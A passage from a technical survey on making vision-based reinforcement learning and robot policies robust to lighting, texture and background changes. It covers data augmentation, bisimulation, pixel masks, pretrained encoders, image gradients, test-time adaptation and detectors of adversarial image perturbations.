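- The easy and hard colour tests randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body.
- The easy video test replaces the sky with natural videos.
- The hard video test replaces the whole background, including the floor.

These tests measure robustness to changes in colour and background. None of them varies the position or brightness of a light source, so this robustness may not carry over to shadows or highlights.

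The table averages the published scores over five tasks, including walking and balancing a pole. The highest possible score is 1,000. SODA, Hansen and Wang's own method, trains the agent on clean images while a separate loss makes the encoder produce similar features for clean and augmented ones.

| Method | Hard colour test | Easy video test |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
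| SODA with random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

SVEA performed much better than crops and shifts alone. Random convolution worked as well as overlay for new colours but much worse for videos. Hansen and Wang suggest that random convolution produces too little variety in texture and local colour. It applies the same filters across the whole image, whereas an overlaid photograph changes each region differently.

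Strong augmentation doesn't always need a special method, but the risk of going without one depends heavily on the augmentation. On the easy video test, adding random convolution directly to RAD lowered the average score from 521 to 277, while random overlay raised it to 743.

Agents still struggled with the hard videos. On the walking task, RAD's score fell from 606 with the easy videos to 56 with the hard ones, and SODA's fell from 768 to 381. Hansen and Wang suspect that agents without strong augmentation had learned to use shadows, which predicted reward in training but could disappear in the tests.

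Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm in one scene and tested it in 25 others with different cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds. At pushing a cube, SVEA succeeded 72% of the time in the training scene and 48% in the new ones. DrQ fell from 76% to 26%, and DrQ with random convolution hardly learned the task. Since lighting wasn't varied separately, these results don't show how much SVEA helped with lighting changes.

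### When colour jitter hides the red block

Augmentation is safe only if the altered image calls for the same behaviour as the original. Hansen and colleagues take a strict form of this condition from the DrQ paper:

Q(s,a) = Q(τ(s,ν),a)

for every state s, action a and random setting ν, where τ is the augmentation. Changing the colour of the wall usually satisfies this. Changing the colour of a block doesn't if the task is to pick up the red one.

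In the grey room with one red and one cyan block, fetching the red block earns a reward of 1. If colour jitter rotates every hue by 0 or 180 degrees with equal probability, an image with a red block on the left comes equally often from a room with the red block on the left and from one with it on the right. An agent that trains only on these images learns a value of 0.5 for both directions, and its success rate is 50%, even on unaltered images.

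SVEA would limit the damage. With α = β = 0.5, half of the weight for this image comes from clean copies and a quarter from augmented copies with no rotation, and left is correct for both. The last quarter comes from rotated images of the opposite arrangement, for which right is correct. The agent learns a value of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right, so it still chooses correctly on every clean image. But the margin between the two values has halved, and the agent would choose the wrong block every time under a filter that rotates the hues.

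The damage also depends on the other objects. If the second block is white, rotating the hues leaves it white, and the agent can succeed by fetching the coloured block. It may then learn to fetch any coloured block instead of the red one, and fail when a blue block replaces the white one.

If a red block and an orange block are 30 degrees apart in hue, rotating the hue of each image by less than 15 degrees either way keeps their colour ranges separate. Larger rotations could make a red block in one image look the same as an orange block in another.

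Domain randomisation can also remove information that the task needs. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their network could identify objects only by size and shape. Training a robot to fetch the red block should vary the lighting and the appearance of the table and walls but keep the blocks' colours fixed.

### Altered demonstrations for robot policies

Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, without bootstrapping. Their training target is the recorded action, so altering the image doesn't add noise to the target. But the action must still be correct for the altered scene.

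Fei and colleagues checked this by replaying LIBERO's recorded demonstrations in a simulator with new lighting, textures, camera positions or distractors, and keeping only the runs that succeeded. They also varied the instructions and the image noise. They then took the version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on all four LIBERO task suites and trained it for another 100,000 steps on the more than 20,000 successful runs.

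| Change in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| New background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| New camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven kinds of change | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The "before" scores differ a little from those in the earlier table, probably because this test uses the final, filtered set of tasks.

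The camera result is impressive, but the same software generated the training and test viewpoints, and their camera angles differed by only 5 degrees. The lighting gain was much smaller, at 2.2 points, because the model already handled most of the lighting tests. With 1,142 tasks, that gain is only about twice its standard error.

Robustness to changes in the arm's starting pose also improved, although the new data didn't vary the pose. Robustness to one factor may carry over to another, or the extra training may have helped even without the new scenes. Fei and colleagues don't report a model trained for the same number of extra steps on unaltered scenes.

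Image generators can repaint a table or change the apparent light in recorded demonstrations without a simulator. The robot then learns to match the edited frames with the original actions. Peng and colleagues cite *Scaling robot learning with semantically imagined experience* (2023), by Yu and colleagues, as an example of using generative editing to diversify training images.

Editing images allows real recordings to be reused, but nobody can check the result by replaying the action, as Fei and colleagues could, because the edited scene exists only as an image. If the generator moves the edge of a bowl by a centimetre, the recorded grasp becomes a wrong example. Retexturing the wall is therefore less risky than editing anything near the gripper. Relighting a frame can also produce shadows that don't match the objects.

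### Training a policy to ignore some changes and react to others

Varied images alone don't tell a policy which changes matter. Peng and colleagues add this information while fine-tuning VLAs with reinforcement learning. Their robot must put a named object on a plate in the simulator ManiSkill3. For each image o, they make two altered versions:

1. In o_same, the robot, target and plate stay as they are, while a different empty background replaces everything else.
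2. In o_moved, the target object has a new position or orientation.

The policy should act the same way for o and o_same, but differently for o and o_moved. The training loss is

L = L_PPO + α D(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_same)) − β min(c, D(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_moved)))

L_PPO is the standard loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first added term penalises the agent for reacting to a new background, and the second rewards it for reacting to a moved target, up to a limit c that keeps training stable.

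Without the last term, a policy could satisfy the first term by always doing the same thing. PPO already discourages such a policy because it would earn little task reward, but the last term does so more directly.

Both ordinary PPO and the new method trained on scenes with 16 table textures and one lighting setup. One set of tests used 5 new textures, and another used 20 new lighting combinations. Other tests moved the target outside its usual area or added up to eight distractors.

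| Model and training | New texture | New lighting | New target position | More clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 87.0% | 72.1% | 83.6% | 68.9% |
| OpenVLA, both added terms | 94.5% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| π0.5, PPO | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| π0.5, same-action term only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| π0.5, different-action term only | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% |
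| π0.5, both added terms | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% |

The same-action term provided most of the benefit for π0.5. With both terms, its success rate under new lighting rose by 23 points to just over half, even though the lighting never changed in training.

In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, π0.5 performed almost as well under new lighting as under the original lighting. One likely reason for the difference is that the ManiSkill3 robot had no wrist camera. The simulators, fine-tuning and strength of the lighting changes also differed.

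The method adds no computation once the robot is in use. But all the tests were in simulation, and the simulator provided perfect object outlines for making the altered images. On a real robot, another network would have to estimate those outlines, and its mistakes could erase part of the target or leave a distractor in place.

### Does robustness to one factor transfer to another?

Peng and colleagues' results show that robustness can transfer from backgrounds and distractors to lighting. They also suggest that varied textures alone may not be enough, since π0.5, trained with ordinary PPO on the same 16 textures, succeeded only 28.5% of the time under new lighting. But without a model trained on a single texture for comparison, we can't tell how much the variety helped.

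The way Peng and colleagues made the altered images may explain some of the transfer. The replacement backgrounds came from scenes with all objects hidden. If the simulator drew shadows, pasting the robot and target onto these backgrounds would have removed the shadows they cast on the table. The policy would have learned to act the same way with and without those shadows, which would help prepare it for a change in lighting. Repeating the experiment with the shadows left in would test this.

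Transfer also occurred on the DMControl benchmark, where training with photographs laid over the image helped agents cope with new colours, although the overlaid images looked little like the test scenes. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When Hansen and Wang tested agents with video backgrounds, those trained with randomised colours scored 503 on average over the five tasks, compared with 521 for RAD, which had no colour randomisation.

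An overlaid photograph changes colour, texture and brightness differently in each part of the image, whereas changing only the colours leaves most surfaces plain. Transfer therefore seems more likely when the changes in training are more varied than those in the test. If so, training on shadows, highlights and light from one side would work better than training on changes in overall brightness, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

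## Representations that discard lighting and texture

An encoder trained with augmentation can still represent a lamp's brightness in its features, as long as the policy learns not to use it. Other methods shape the features themselves so that less information about lighting and texture reaches the part of the network that chooses the action. These methods may also discard information the task needs.

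### Invariance and sufficiency

Features are invariant to a nuisance factor if they stay the same whenever only that factor changes. They are sufficient for a task if they still determine the right action, meaning two images with the same features never require different actions.

The left-right agent shows that each property can exist without the other. One half of its image has a brightness of 120 and the other half 80, and the target is on the brighter side. A dim lamp multiplies both numbers by 0.7.

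| Features | Target left, bright | Target left, dim | Target right, bright | Target right, dim | Invariant? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both brightnesses | 120, 80 | 84, 56 | 80, 120 | 56, 84 | No | Yes |
| Brighter half ÷ darker half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Left half ÷ right half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of both halves | 200 | 140 | 200 | 140 | No | No |

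If the features don't change with the lamp, the action probabilities don't either, so the induced state policy is the same under every lamp and the visual gap is exactly zero. But an agent that received only the ratio of the brighter half to the darker one would succeed only half the time under any lamp. More training couldn't help, because the encoder has discarded the information about which half is brighter.

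Sufficiency alone isn't enough either, since a policy that receives both brightnesses can still learn the threshold that fails in dim light.

Whether a representation is invariant and sufficient depends on the lighting changes and the task. The ratio of left to right is no longer invariant if a new lamp lights only one side, and it isn't sufficient for an agent that must also switch on a light when the room is dark.

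### Bisimulation: comparing images by their consequences

Nobody can write down the right ratio for a camera image, so the encoder has to learn which differences matter. Under the bisimulation criterion, the differences between two states don't matter if the states are bisimilar, meaning that every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities.

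The bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

d(s₁,s₂) = max_a [(1 − c)|R(s₁,a) − R(s₂,a)| + c W(P(·|s₁,a), P(·|s₂,a); d)]

R is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later differences. Here s₁ and s₂ can be images, treated as states.

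Suppose the left-right agent's target and lamp stay fixed. Take two images with the target on the left, one bright and one dim. Each action earns the same reward in both images, and the next step presents the same pair, so the distance between them satisfies d = c·d. Since c is below 1, d must be 0. If the targets are on opposite sides, going left earns 1 in one image and 0 in the other, so d = (1 − c) + c·d, which gives d = 1. Like the ratio of left to right, the metric depends on the target's side but not on the lamp.

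Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC uses the actions the agent actually took. It draws pairs of images from the agent's stored experience and computes their features z₁ and z₂. A learned model P̂ predicts the next features, and training reduces

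(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂(P̂(·|z₁,a₁), P̂(·|z₂,a₂)))²

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between features, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell curves. Nothing in this loss requires the features to reproduce the image, so the encoder has no need to store the clouds or the wallpaper.

Amy Zhang and colleagues also bound the cost of grouping images that lie within a distance ε of one another. If the learned distances are wrong by at most L, the optimal value changes by no more than

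2(ε + L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

With γ = c = 0.99, the bound is 20,000(ε + L), so it is about as loose as the earlier bound on losses to an adversary and can't certify a trained encoder.

In DeepMind Control tasks with natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than methods that reconstruct the image. An encoder trained with simple moving circles in the background also worked when the background was video. In simulated motorway driving with clouds, shadows and a moving sun, DBC agents drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain soft actor-critic (SAC).

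The learned features depend on the training task. Features learned for walking also worked for standing and running, but Amy Zhang and colleagues expect them to fail for picking up objects, since a walking robot can ignore those objects.

### Where bisimulation falls short

Using the agent's own actions creates a circular problem. If the left-right agent still applies its threshold of 100 and the target is on the left, it earns 1 under the bright lamp and 0 under the dim one. DBC compares these rewards and pushes the two images' features apart, although both images show the same state. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of distance is guaranteed to ignore nuisance factors if the policy already does, but not for policies in general.

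DBC can also compare only the images in its training data. If the lighting never changes during training, no two images differ only in lighting, so the loss can't train the encoder to ignore it. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that every method they tested performed poorly when agents trained with one still background image were then tested with another.

One study compared five methods of this family with two simpler ones in 370 combinations of task and distraction. The simpler ones were SAC, which has no extra loss for the encoder, and DeepMDP, which trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next features. DBC did worst. RAP, a later method in the family, did best on most image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP also did well. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in this literature, were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones.

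To measure the features directly, Luo and colleagues define a denoising factor:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of two observations of the same state with different distractions, and N is the average distance between random pairs. Any encoder with P = 0 and N above 0 scores 1, whether it is perfect or records only whether the robot's arm is raised. The factor therefore measures invariance well but sufficiency only weakly.

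Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders on the metric loss alone in six tasks where the agent received numbers instead of images. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next features. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally didn't help. Normalising the features often mattered more. In one hard task, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 but left DBC's at about 97.

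These results suggest that the bisimulation metric contributed less to earlier successes than the other parts of those methods. Researchers are still developing bisimulation methods. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the original metric as too pessimistic because it considers the worst case. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a model that predicts future features, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests another variant on distracting versions of simulated control and robot tasks.

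### Masks that dim irrelevant pixels

*MaDi* (Masking Distractions; Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) removes information from the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying the image by these numbers dims some pixels and leaves others visible. This network increases the number of parameters by only 0.2%.

MaDi trains its mask network without labels, using the same loss as the network that estimates Q-values. Hiding the robot's leg makes those estimates worse, so the mask learns to keep the leg visible. It learns to dim irrelevant pixels because of the random overlays that MaDi takes from SVEA. The overlays change an irrelevant pixel's value each time the agent revisits a stored image, while the correct Q-value stays the same, so dimming the pixel makes the estimates steadier.

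The masks hardly help without augmentation. These are average scores over six tasks in the hard video test:

| | No augmentation | Random overlay |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Learned mask | 183 | 664 |

Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red circle on a screen, then played videos behind the circle. Near the end of each episode, MaDi earned a reward of 1.95 per step without the videos and 0.74 with them, while SVEA earned 1.18 and 0.47. Both kept about 40% of their reward, so MaDi was better at the task but no better at preserving its performance when the videos played.

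MaDi defines a pixel as a distraction if changing it alone never affects the optimal policy or its value, and concludes that such pixels can be safely masked. But masking several of them together can remove information the agent needs. If a ball covers four pixels and any three are enough to locate it, each of the four counts as a distraction, yet masking all of them hides the ball. MaDi's training avoids this problem because the loss reflects the effect of the whole mask.

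Masking out the background helps an agent cope with a moving background more than with a new lamp. The lamp also changes the pixels that show the object the agent needs to see, such as a bowl, and a mask that keeps those pixels visible keeps most of the lamp's effect on them.

### Encoders pretrained on large image collections

Developers can also pretrain an encoder on millions of images from many places, which include lighting conditions that a few hundred robot demonstrations lack. They often freeze the encoder afterward and train only the policy that uses its features.

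Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks with new lighting, textures and distracting objects. Some encoders were trained on ordinary photographs. Four others were designed for robot control and mostly trained on videos of people handling objects. Two of these four did very well in the training scenes, but the specialised encoders had no advantage under the visual shifts, where the best of them ranked seventh.

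Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how much attention to give each. Among these models, the best predictor of robustness was how closely this attention followed the outlines of objects. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor a preference for shape over texture predicted robustness. In one example, the attention of MVP, a robot encoder, moved towards a box of sugar that was irrelevant to the task.

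More recent work gives the encoder information about actions. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, used 32,041 hours of first-person video of people and 88 hours of robot data. Their encoder, CAIP, works as follows:

1. The position and orientation of 21 points on each hand stand in for a robot's actions.
2. One network turns about two seconds of future hand movement into a list of features.
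3. The image encoder does the same for the current image, guided by a written instruction.
4. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same moment and dissimilar when they don't.

An image feature that carries no information about the coming movement doesn't help with this matching. Lighting usually carries none, though a kitchen's lighting could help if certain movements are more likely under it. The loss also treats two clips with nearly the same movement as a mismatch, which Sharma and colleagues identify as a weakness.

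They froze the encoder and trained policies for a two-armed robot with human-like hands, using up to 200 demonstrations per task. Over six tasks, CAIP averaged 76.0%, and the next best encoder 43.4%. They then changed the light for three tasks:

| Encoder | Usual light | Dimmed light | Extra bulb casting shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 ViT | 36.1% | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 17.4% | 5.6% |
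| CAIP | 81.3% | 43.1% | 51.4% |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every lighting condition, but in the dark it kept 53% of its usual success rate, while Qwen3.5's encoder kept 67%. Sharma and colleagues argue that a policy with a low success rate has less room to fall. Comparing proportional losses already accounts for that, although the comparison is rough because there were only 12 trials per task.

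CAIP's lead in the dark is therefore clearer evidence of a better policy than of invariant features. The lighting test also omits SigLIP 2, the encoder CAIP's training started from, so it can't show whether learning about hand movements made the encoder more resistant to lighting changes.

### Predicting object outlines instead of pixels

Some robot policies contain a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. A world model that predicts video must learn to reproduce reflections and wallpaper as well as the gripper's movement. The information its features need to contain therefore depends on what it predicts.

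*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to predict semantic masks, which label the pixels belonging to the robot and to each relevant object and leave out the rest. A separate program labels the demonstration videos. In a second stage, the model learns to choose actions, and this training also adjusts its visual features. Once trained, the model uses ordinary camera images and needs no labels.

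Lou and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks: putting food in a basket, putting a pen in a drawer, pouring water and shelving a book. They ran 20 trials per task in each condition. The policies they compared it with included GE-ACT, which predicts ordinary video.

| Policy | Usual scene | Brighter or dimmer light | New object colours | New tablecloth | Average share kept |
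|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.53 |
| π0 | 38.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% | 13.8% | 0.49 |
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 0.62 |

Under new lighting, Mask World Model's successes fell from 54 to 45 out of 80 trials, and GE-ACT's fell from 19 to 15, so they kept 83% and 79% of their usual success. This difference is too small to show that predicting masks made the policy more resistant to lighting changes, though Mask World Model still succeeded far more often than the others. The test varied only the strength of the light, so it provides little evidence about coloured lamps or new shadows.

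The tablecloth result is more surprising, because the masks leave out the table, yet the policy's performance fell by 40 percentage points with a new cloth. The likely reason is that the cloth is absent only from the prediction target. The network still receives the whole colour image and has to find the objects in it. If the demonstrations all had the same cloth, the network may have learned to find objects against that cloth.

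Simulated tests in ordinary scenes compare video and mask prediction more directly. When a separate network inferred actions from the predicted images, switching from video to masks raised average success on LIBERO from 67.5% to 81.0%. When the policy used the model's internal features instead, the averages were 91.9% with video and 91.8% with masks. (Lou and colleagues give 87.3% for the video version in their text, but the four scores in their table average 91.9%.) Masks may therefore help less when the policy can use these internal features.

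### Why image gradients ignore brightness and contrast

A fixed calculation can guarantee invariance to some changes without training. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), for example, records the strength and direction of the edges in each small part of an image.

Suppose a lamp changes the brightness s of every pixel to αs + β, with α above 0. The difference between two neighbouring pixels becomes

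(αs₂ + β) − (αs₁ + β) = α(s₂ − s₁)

so the offset β vanishes. A histogram h adds up the sizes of these differences for each range of directions, so it becomes αh. Dividing by its length removes α too:

αh / ‖αh‖ = h / ‖h‖

For example, adjacent pixels with values 40, 60 and 100 have differences of 20 and 40. Halving the values and adding 30 gives 50, 60 and 80, with differences of 10 and 20. Dividing each pair of differences by its Euclidean length gives 0.45 and 0.89 in both cases.

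The brightness-contrast change that ruined the JamesBond agent's performance in Korkmaz's tests multiplied each pixel value by α = 0.9 and added β = 20. The resulting values lie between 20 and 249.5, so none are clipped, and normalised image gradients would have been the same apart from rounding.

Dong and colleagues use a version that normalises each block of 16×16 pixels separately. The lamp's effect therefore has to fit a single α and β only within each block, so light that fades slowly across a table also cancels almost completely.

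Cast shadows break the invariance because α differs on either side of the shadow's border. A plain table with a brightness of 100 has no gradients, but a shadow that halves the light on part of it creates a step of 50. Normalisation can exaggerate faint shadows. If the border is the only edge in its block, a step of 2 produces nearly the same normalised histogram as a step of 50.

A coloured lamp dims a red bowl and a blue plate by different factors, which can weaken or erase the edge between them when the image is converted to grey.

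### What robots lose when gradients replace colour

Dong and colleagues tested two ways of using image gradients in Fast-WAM, the policy that learns to predict future video. One version replaced the colour images with gradient histograms in both the policy's input and its prediction target. The other, HOG-WAM, kept the colour images and learned to predict future gradients as an extra training task. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus.

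| Change in the test | Fast-WAM | Gradients replace colour | HOG-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background textures | 67.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% |
| New lighting | 90.9% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| New camera viewpoint | 64.6% | 43.2% | 68.7% |
| New wording of the instruction | 73.8% | 60.6% | 73.7% |
| Image noise | 74.1% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| All seven kinds of change | 74.5% | 66.8% | 75.3% |

Replacing colour helped only with the two changes that affect appearance alone. The 7.8-point gain with new textures is convincing. The 0.9-point gain under new lighting is smaller than the standard error for about 1,100 tasks, assuming the two sets of trials are independent. Fast-WAM also had little room to improve there. The lighting score combines changes in strength and colour with changes in shadows, so it doesn't measure the harm from shadows separately.

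Overall success fell by 7.7 points because gradients aren't enough for many of the tasks. Dong and colleagues point out that an instruction may identify an object by its colour, which the histograms discard. Noise also affects gradients more than brightness. If each pixel has independent noise of size σ, the difference between two pixels has noise of √2 σ, while the difference itself is often small.

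HOG-WAM's encoder still receives colour images, so it keeps colour information but isn't guaranteed to discard lighting. Learning to predict gradients didn't make it insensitive to lighting. It scored 2.5 points below Fast-WAM under new lighting and 2.7 points below it with new textures. Only its improvement with image noise was statistically clear.

On a real robot arm, HOG-WAM raised average success over four tasks from 40% to 59% with clean images and from 17% to 24% with noisy ones. Most of the gain with clean images came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 32% to 80%. Dong and colleagues didn't vary the room's lighting in these trials. In simulation, HOG-WAM succeeded 91.5% of the time on darkened images and 90.0% under a warm filter, both less than a percentage point above Fast-WAM.

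## Adapting to visual change and detecting it after deployment

Developers choose training images and encoders before they know what the robot's new room will look like. After deployment, the policy can adjust to the images it receives, or a detector can warn that the policy is likely to fail. If glare has wiped out part of the image, the robot may need a better sensor instead.

### Learning from images without rewards

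A robot at work usually receives no rewards, so it can't continue ordinary reinforcement learning. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, instead keep training the encoder on an extra task that supplies its own correct answers. Their network has an encoder, an action head that turns features into actions, and another head for the extra task. The method works as follows:

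1. Before deployment, all three parts train together to minimise J + αL, where J is the reinforcement learning loss, L is the loss on the extra task and α is a weight.
2. In the new environment, the agent calculates L from the images it has just received.
3. It takes one gradient step that reduces L by adjusting the encoder and the extra head. The action head stays fixed.
4. It chooses its next action using the adjusted encoder, then returns to step 2.

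For controlling a body or an arm, the extra task is inverse dynamics, which means predicting from two consecutive images which action the agent took between them. The correct answer is available because the agent chose the action. Hansen and colleagues rejected the opposite task, predicting the next features from the action, because an encoder can solve it perfectly by giving every image the same features.

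Adaptation raised the return on each of nine DeepMind Control tasks with randomly changed colours, increasing the average from 489 to 532. Most of this gain came from adjustments that built up over time. When the agent discarded each adjustment after one step, the average was only 497. Adaptation also remained stable in episodes ten times as long, and it barely changed performance in the original scene.

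The researchers then moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. Under moving disco lights, adaptation raised success from 72% to 84% at pushing a cube and from 88% to 92% at reaching for a target. With 25 runs per condition, these are gains of three runs and one run, which could easily be chance. The gains with a patterned tablecloth were larger, from 64% to 88% and from 56% to 80%, but the cloth also increased friction, so the change wasn't purely visual.

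These agents had trained in a single scene, with random crops as their only augmentation, so the results don't show how much adaptation would improve a policy already trained on varied images.

### When adaptation harms the policy

In a 3D maze, Hansen and colleagues compared inverse dynamics with another extra task, in which the network has to identify whether an image was turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table shows the average scores in mazes with new textures or lights.

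| What changes | Rotation, no adaptation | Rotation, adapting | Inverse dynamics, no adaptation | Inverse dynamics, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −206 | −74 | −302 | −428 |
| Floor | −294 | −209 | −47 | −530 |
| Ceiling | 128 | 281 | 166 | −508 |
| Lights | −84 | 312 | 239 | −460 |

In all four mazes, adapting on rotation helped, while adapting on inverse dynamics hurt. The best score under new lights, 312 (standard error 104), is not clearly better than the 239 (standard error 270) that the inverse-dynamics agent reached without adaptation.

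A short calculation shows why the choice of task matters. If the agent takes a small step of size η to reduce L, the reinforcement learning loss changes by about

−η ∇J · ∇L

where both gradients are with respect to the encoder's parameters. The step helps the policy if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and harms it if they point in opposite directions. Training on both losses together encourages features that suit both tasks, but it can't guarantee that the gradients will still agree under a new lamp. The agent can't check this after deployment either, because calculating ∇J requires rewards.

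Predicting inverse dynamics requires features that reveal the agent's own movement, but it doesn't directly require features that show where a stationary goal is. Predicting rotation requires features that capture the layout of the scene, which are probably more useful in a maze. Hansen and colleagues chose the task by hand and left automatic selection to future work. Someone using this method therefore has to test the extra task on several known visual shifts first, with no guarantee that the next shift will behave similarly.

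### One demonstration in the new conditions

A demonstration gives the robot correct actions to learn from, so there is no uncertainty about whether the extra task matches the real one. Li and colleagues used one demonstration per task to learn a scale and shift for π0.5's visual features, and they also tried learning a larger correction inside the visual encoder from the same amount of data.

This correction replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, it has a million weights, while a 1,000 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 1,000 matrix A have only 32,000 combined. In total, the method trains 4.7 million parameters, compared with 467 million when the researchers applied similar updates across the whole model.

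They tested both corrections on Libero-V, a benchmark that combines new camera viewpoints with the lighting, texture and noise changes from LIBERO-Plus.

| What changes | No adaptation | Scale and shift | Encoder update | Whole-model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 48.5% | 87.1% | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Lighting | 96.2% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| Background texture | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
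| Image noise | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

Nearly all the improvement is under camera changes, because π0.5 had lost little performance under the other changes. The tests on a real arm also changed the viewpoint but not the lighting.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that a scale and shift can restore the original policy, but its condition is too weak because it requires only that the corrected features be close to the average features from the original viewpoint. Multiplying every feature by zero and then adding that average would satisfy the condition, but the robot would act as if it always saw the same image. The demonstration prevents this in practice, because the corrected policy has to reproduce different actions at different moments.

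This approach requires a person to notice the change and demonstrate each task again in the new conditions. The 40 tasks in LIBERO's four main suites would need 40 demonstrations. Repeating them is reasonable after a camera has been moved permanently, but impractical if sunlight through a window changes every hour.

### Comparing the received image with a prediction

Detectors leave the policy unchanged and raise an alarm instead. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the agent's actions. Their detector doesn't compare the predicted and received frames pixel by pixel. It runs the policy on both and compares the resulting action probabilities:

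D = Σ_a |π(a|predicted frame) − π(a|received frame)|

If D exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an attack. Suppose the policy would go left with probability 0.9 given the predicted frame, but with probability 0.2 given the received one. If right is the only other action, D is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. If the frames differed only in the score display, and this didn't affect the policy, D would be zero.

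The researchers attacked half of the frames in five games. Their detector generally did better than three detectors designed for single images. It also distinguished attacked from clean periods when an attack lasted 200 frames in a row. The predictor was then working from attacked frames, but the perturbations had little effect on it because they targeted the policy.

An attacker who knew about the detector could target both networks, and Lin and colleagues didn't test this. They also found that detection got worse as the predictions became less accurate, which is a serious problem for a robot in a busy street.

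The method isn't suited to detecting ordinary changes in lighting. If a new lamp stays on, it appears in the earlier frames too, so a good predictor would include it in the predicted frame. The policy would then choose the same action for the predicted and actual frames, and the detector wouldn't flag the change even if that action was wrong.

### Curvature around an attacked image

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need only the current image. Let J(s) = −log π(a*|s), where a* is the action the policy prefers for image s. The detector moves the image by a small amount η, based on the sign of the gradient of J, and calculates

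κ = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J(s) · η

The last two terms subtract the straight-line approximation of J, so κ would be zero if J were exactly linear around the image. A negative κ means J curves downwards in this direction.

The detector relies on how attackers find their images. Suppose an attacker searches for an image that minimises J_target + D, where J_target is low when the policy prefers the attacker's chosen action and D measures the distance from the original image. At its minimum, the sum can't curve downwards in any direction, so if the curvature of D is at most c, the curvature of J_target must be at least −c. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary images, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the pixels. Real attacks don't always reach an exact minimum, but κ was usually negative for ordinary images and clearly higher for attacked ones.

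The researchers first measured the usual range of κ in unattacked play, then built a detector that flagged images whose κ fell too far outside it. In seven Atari games, with the false-alarm rate set at 1% of frames, the detector caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations and between 71.3% and 98.8% of Carlini-Wagner perturbations, depending on the game.

They also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and tried to keep κ low while giving up no more than 10% of the attack's effect. The detection rate then fell to between 38.1% and 84.9%. This test is much tougher than Lin and colleagues', although a better attack might still exist.

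A new lamp isn't chosen by searching for inputs that make the policy fail, so there is no theoretical reason to expect unusual curvature. The detector might still raise an alarm if the lamp moved κ outside its usual range, but it wasn't designed to find such changes.

### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliar images

An unfamiliar image doesn't always cause a failure. In Cowling's tests, the policies did no worse in normal light than in dim light, yet a detector of unfamiliar colours would have raised alarms in normal light.

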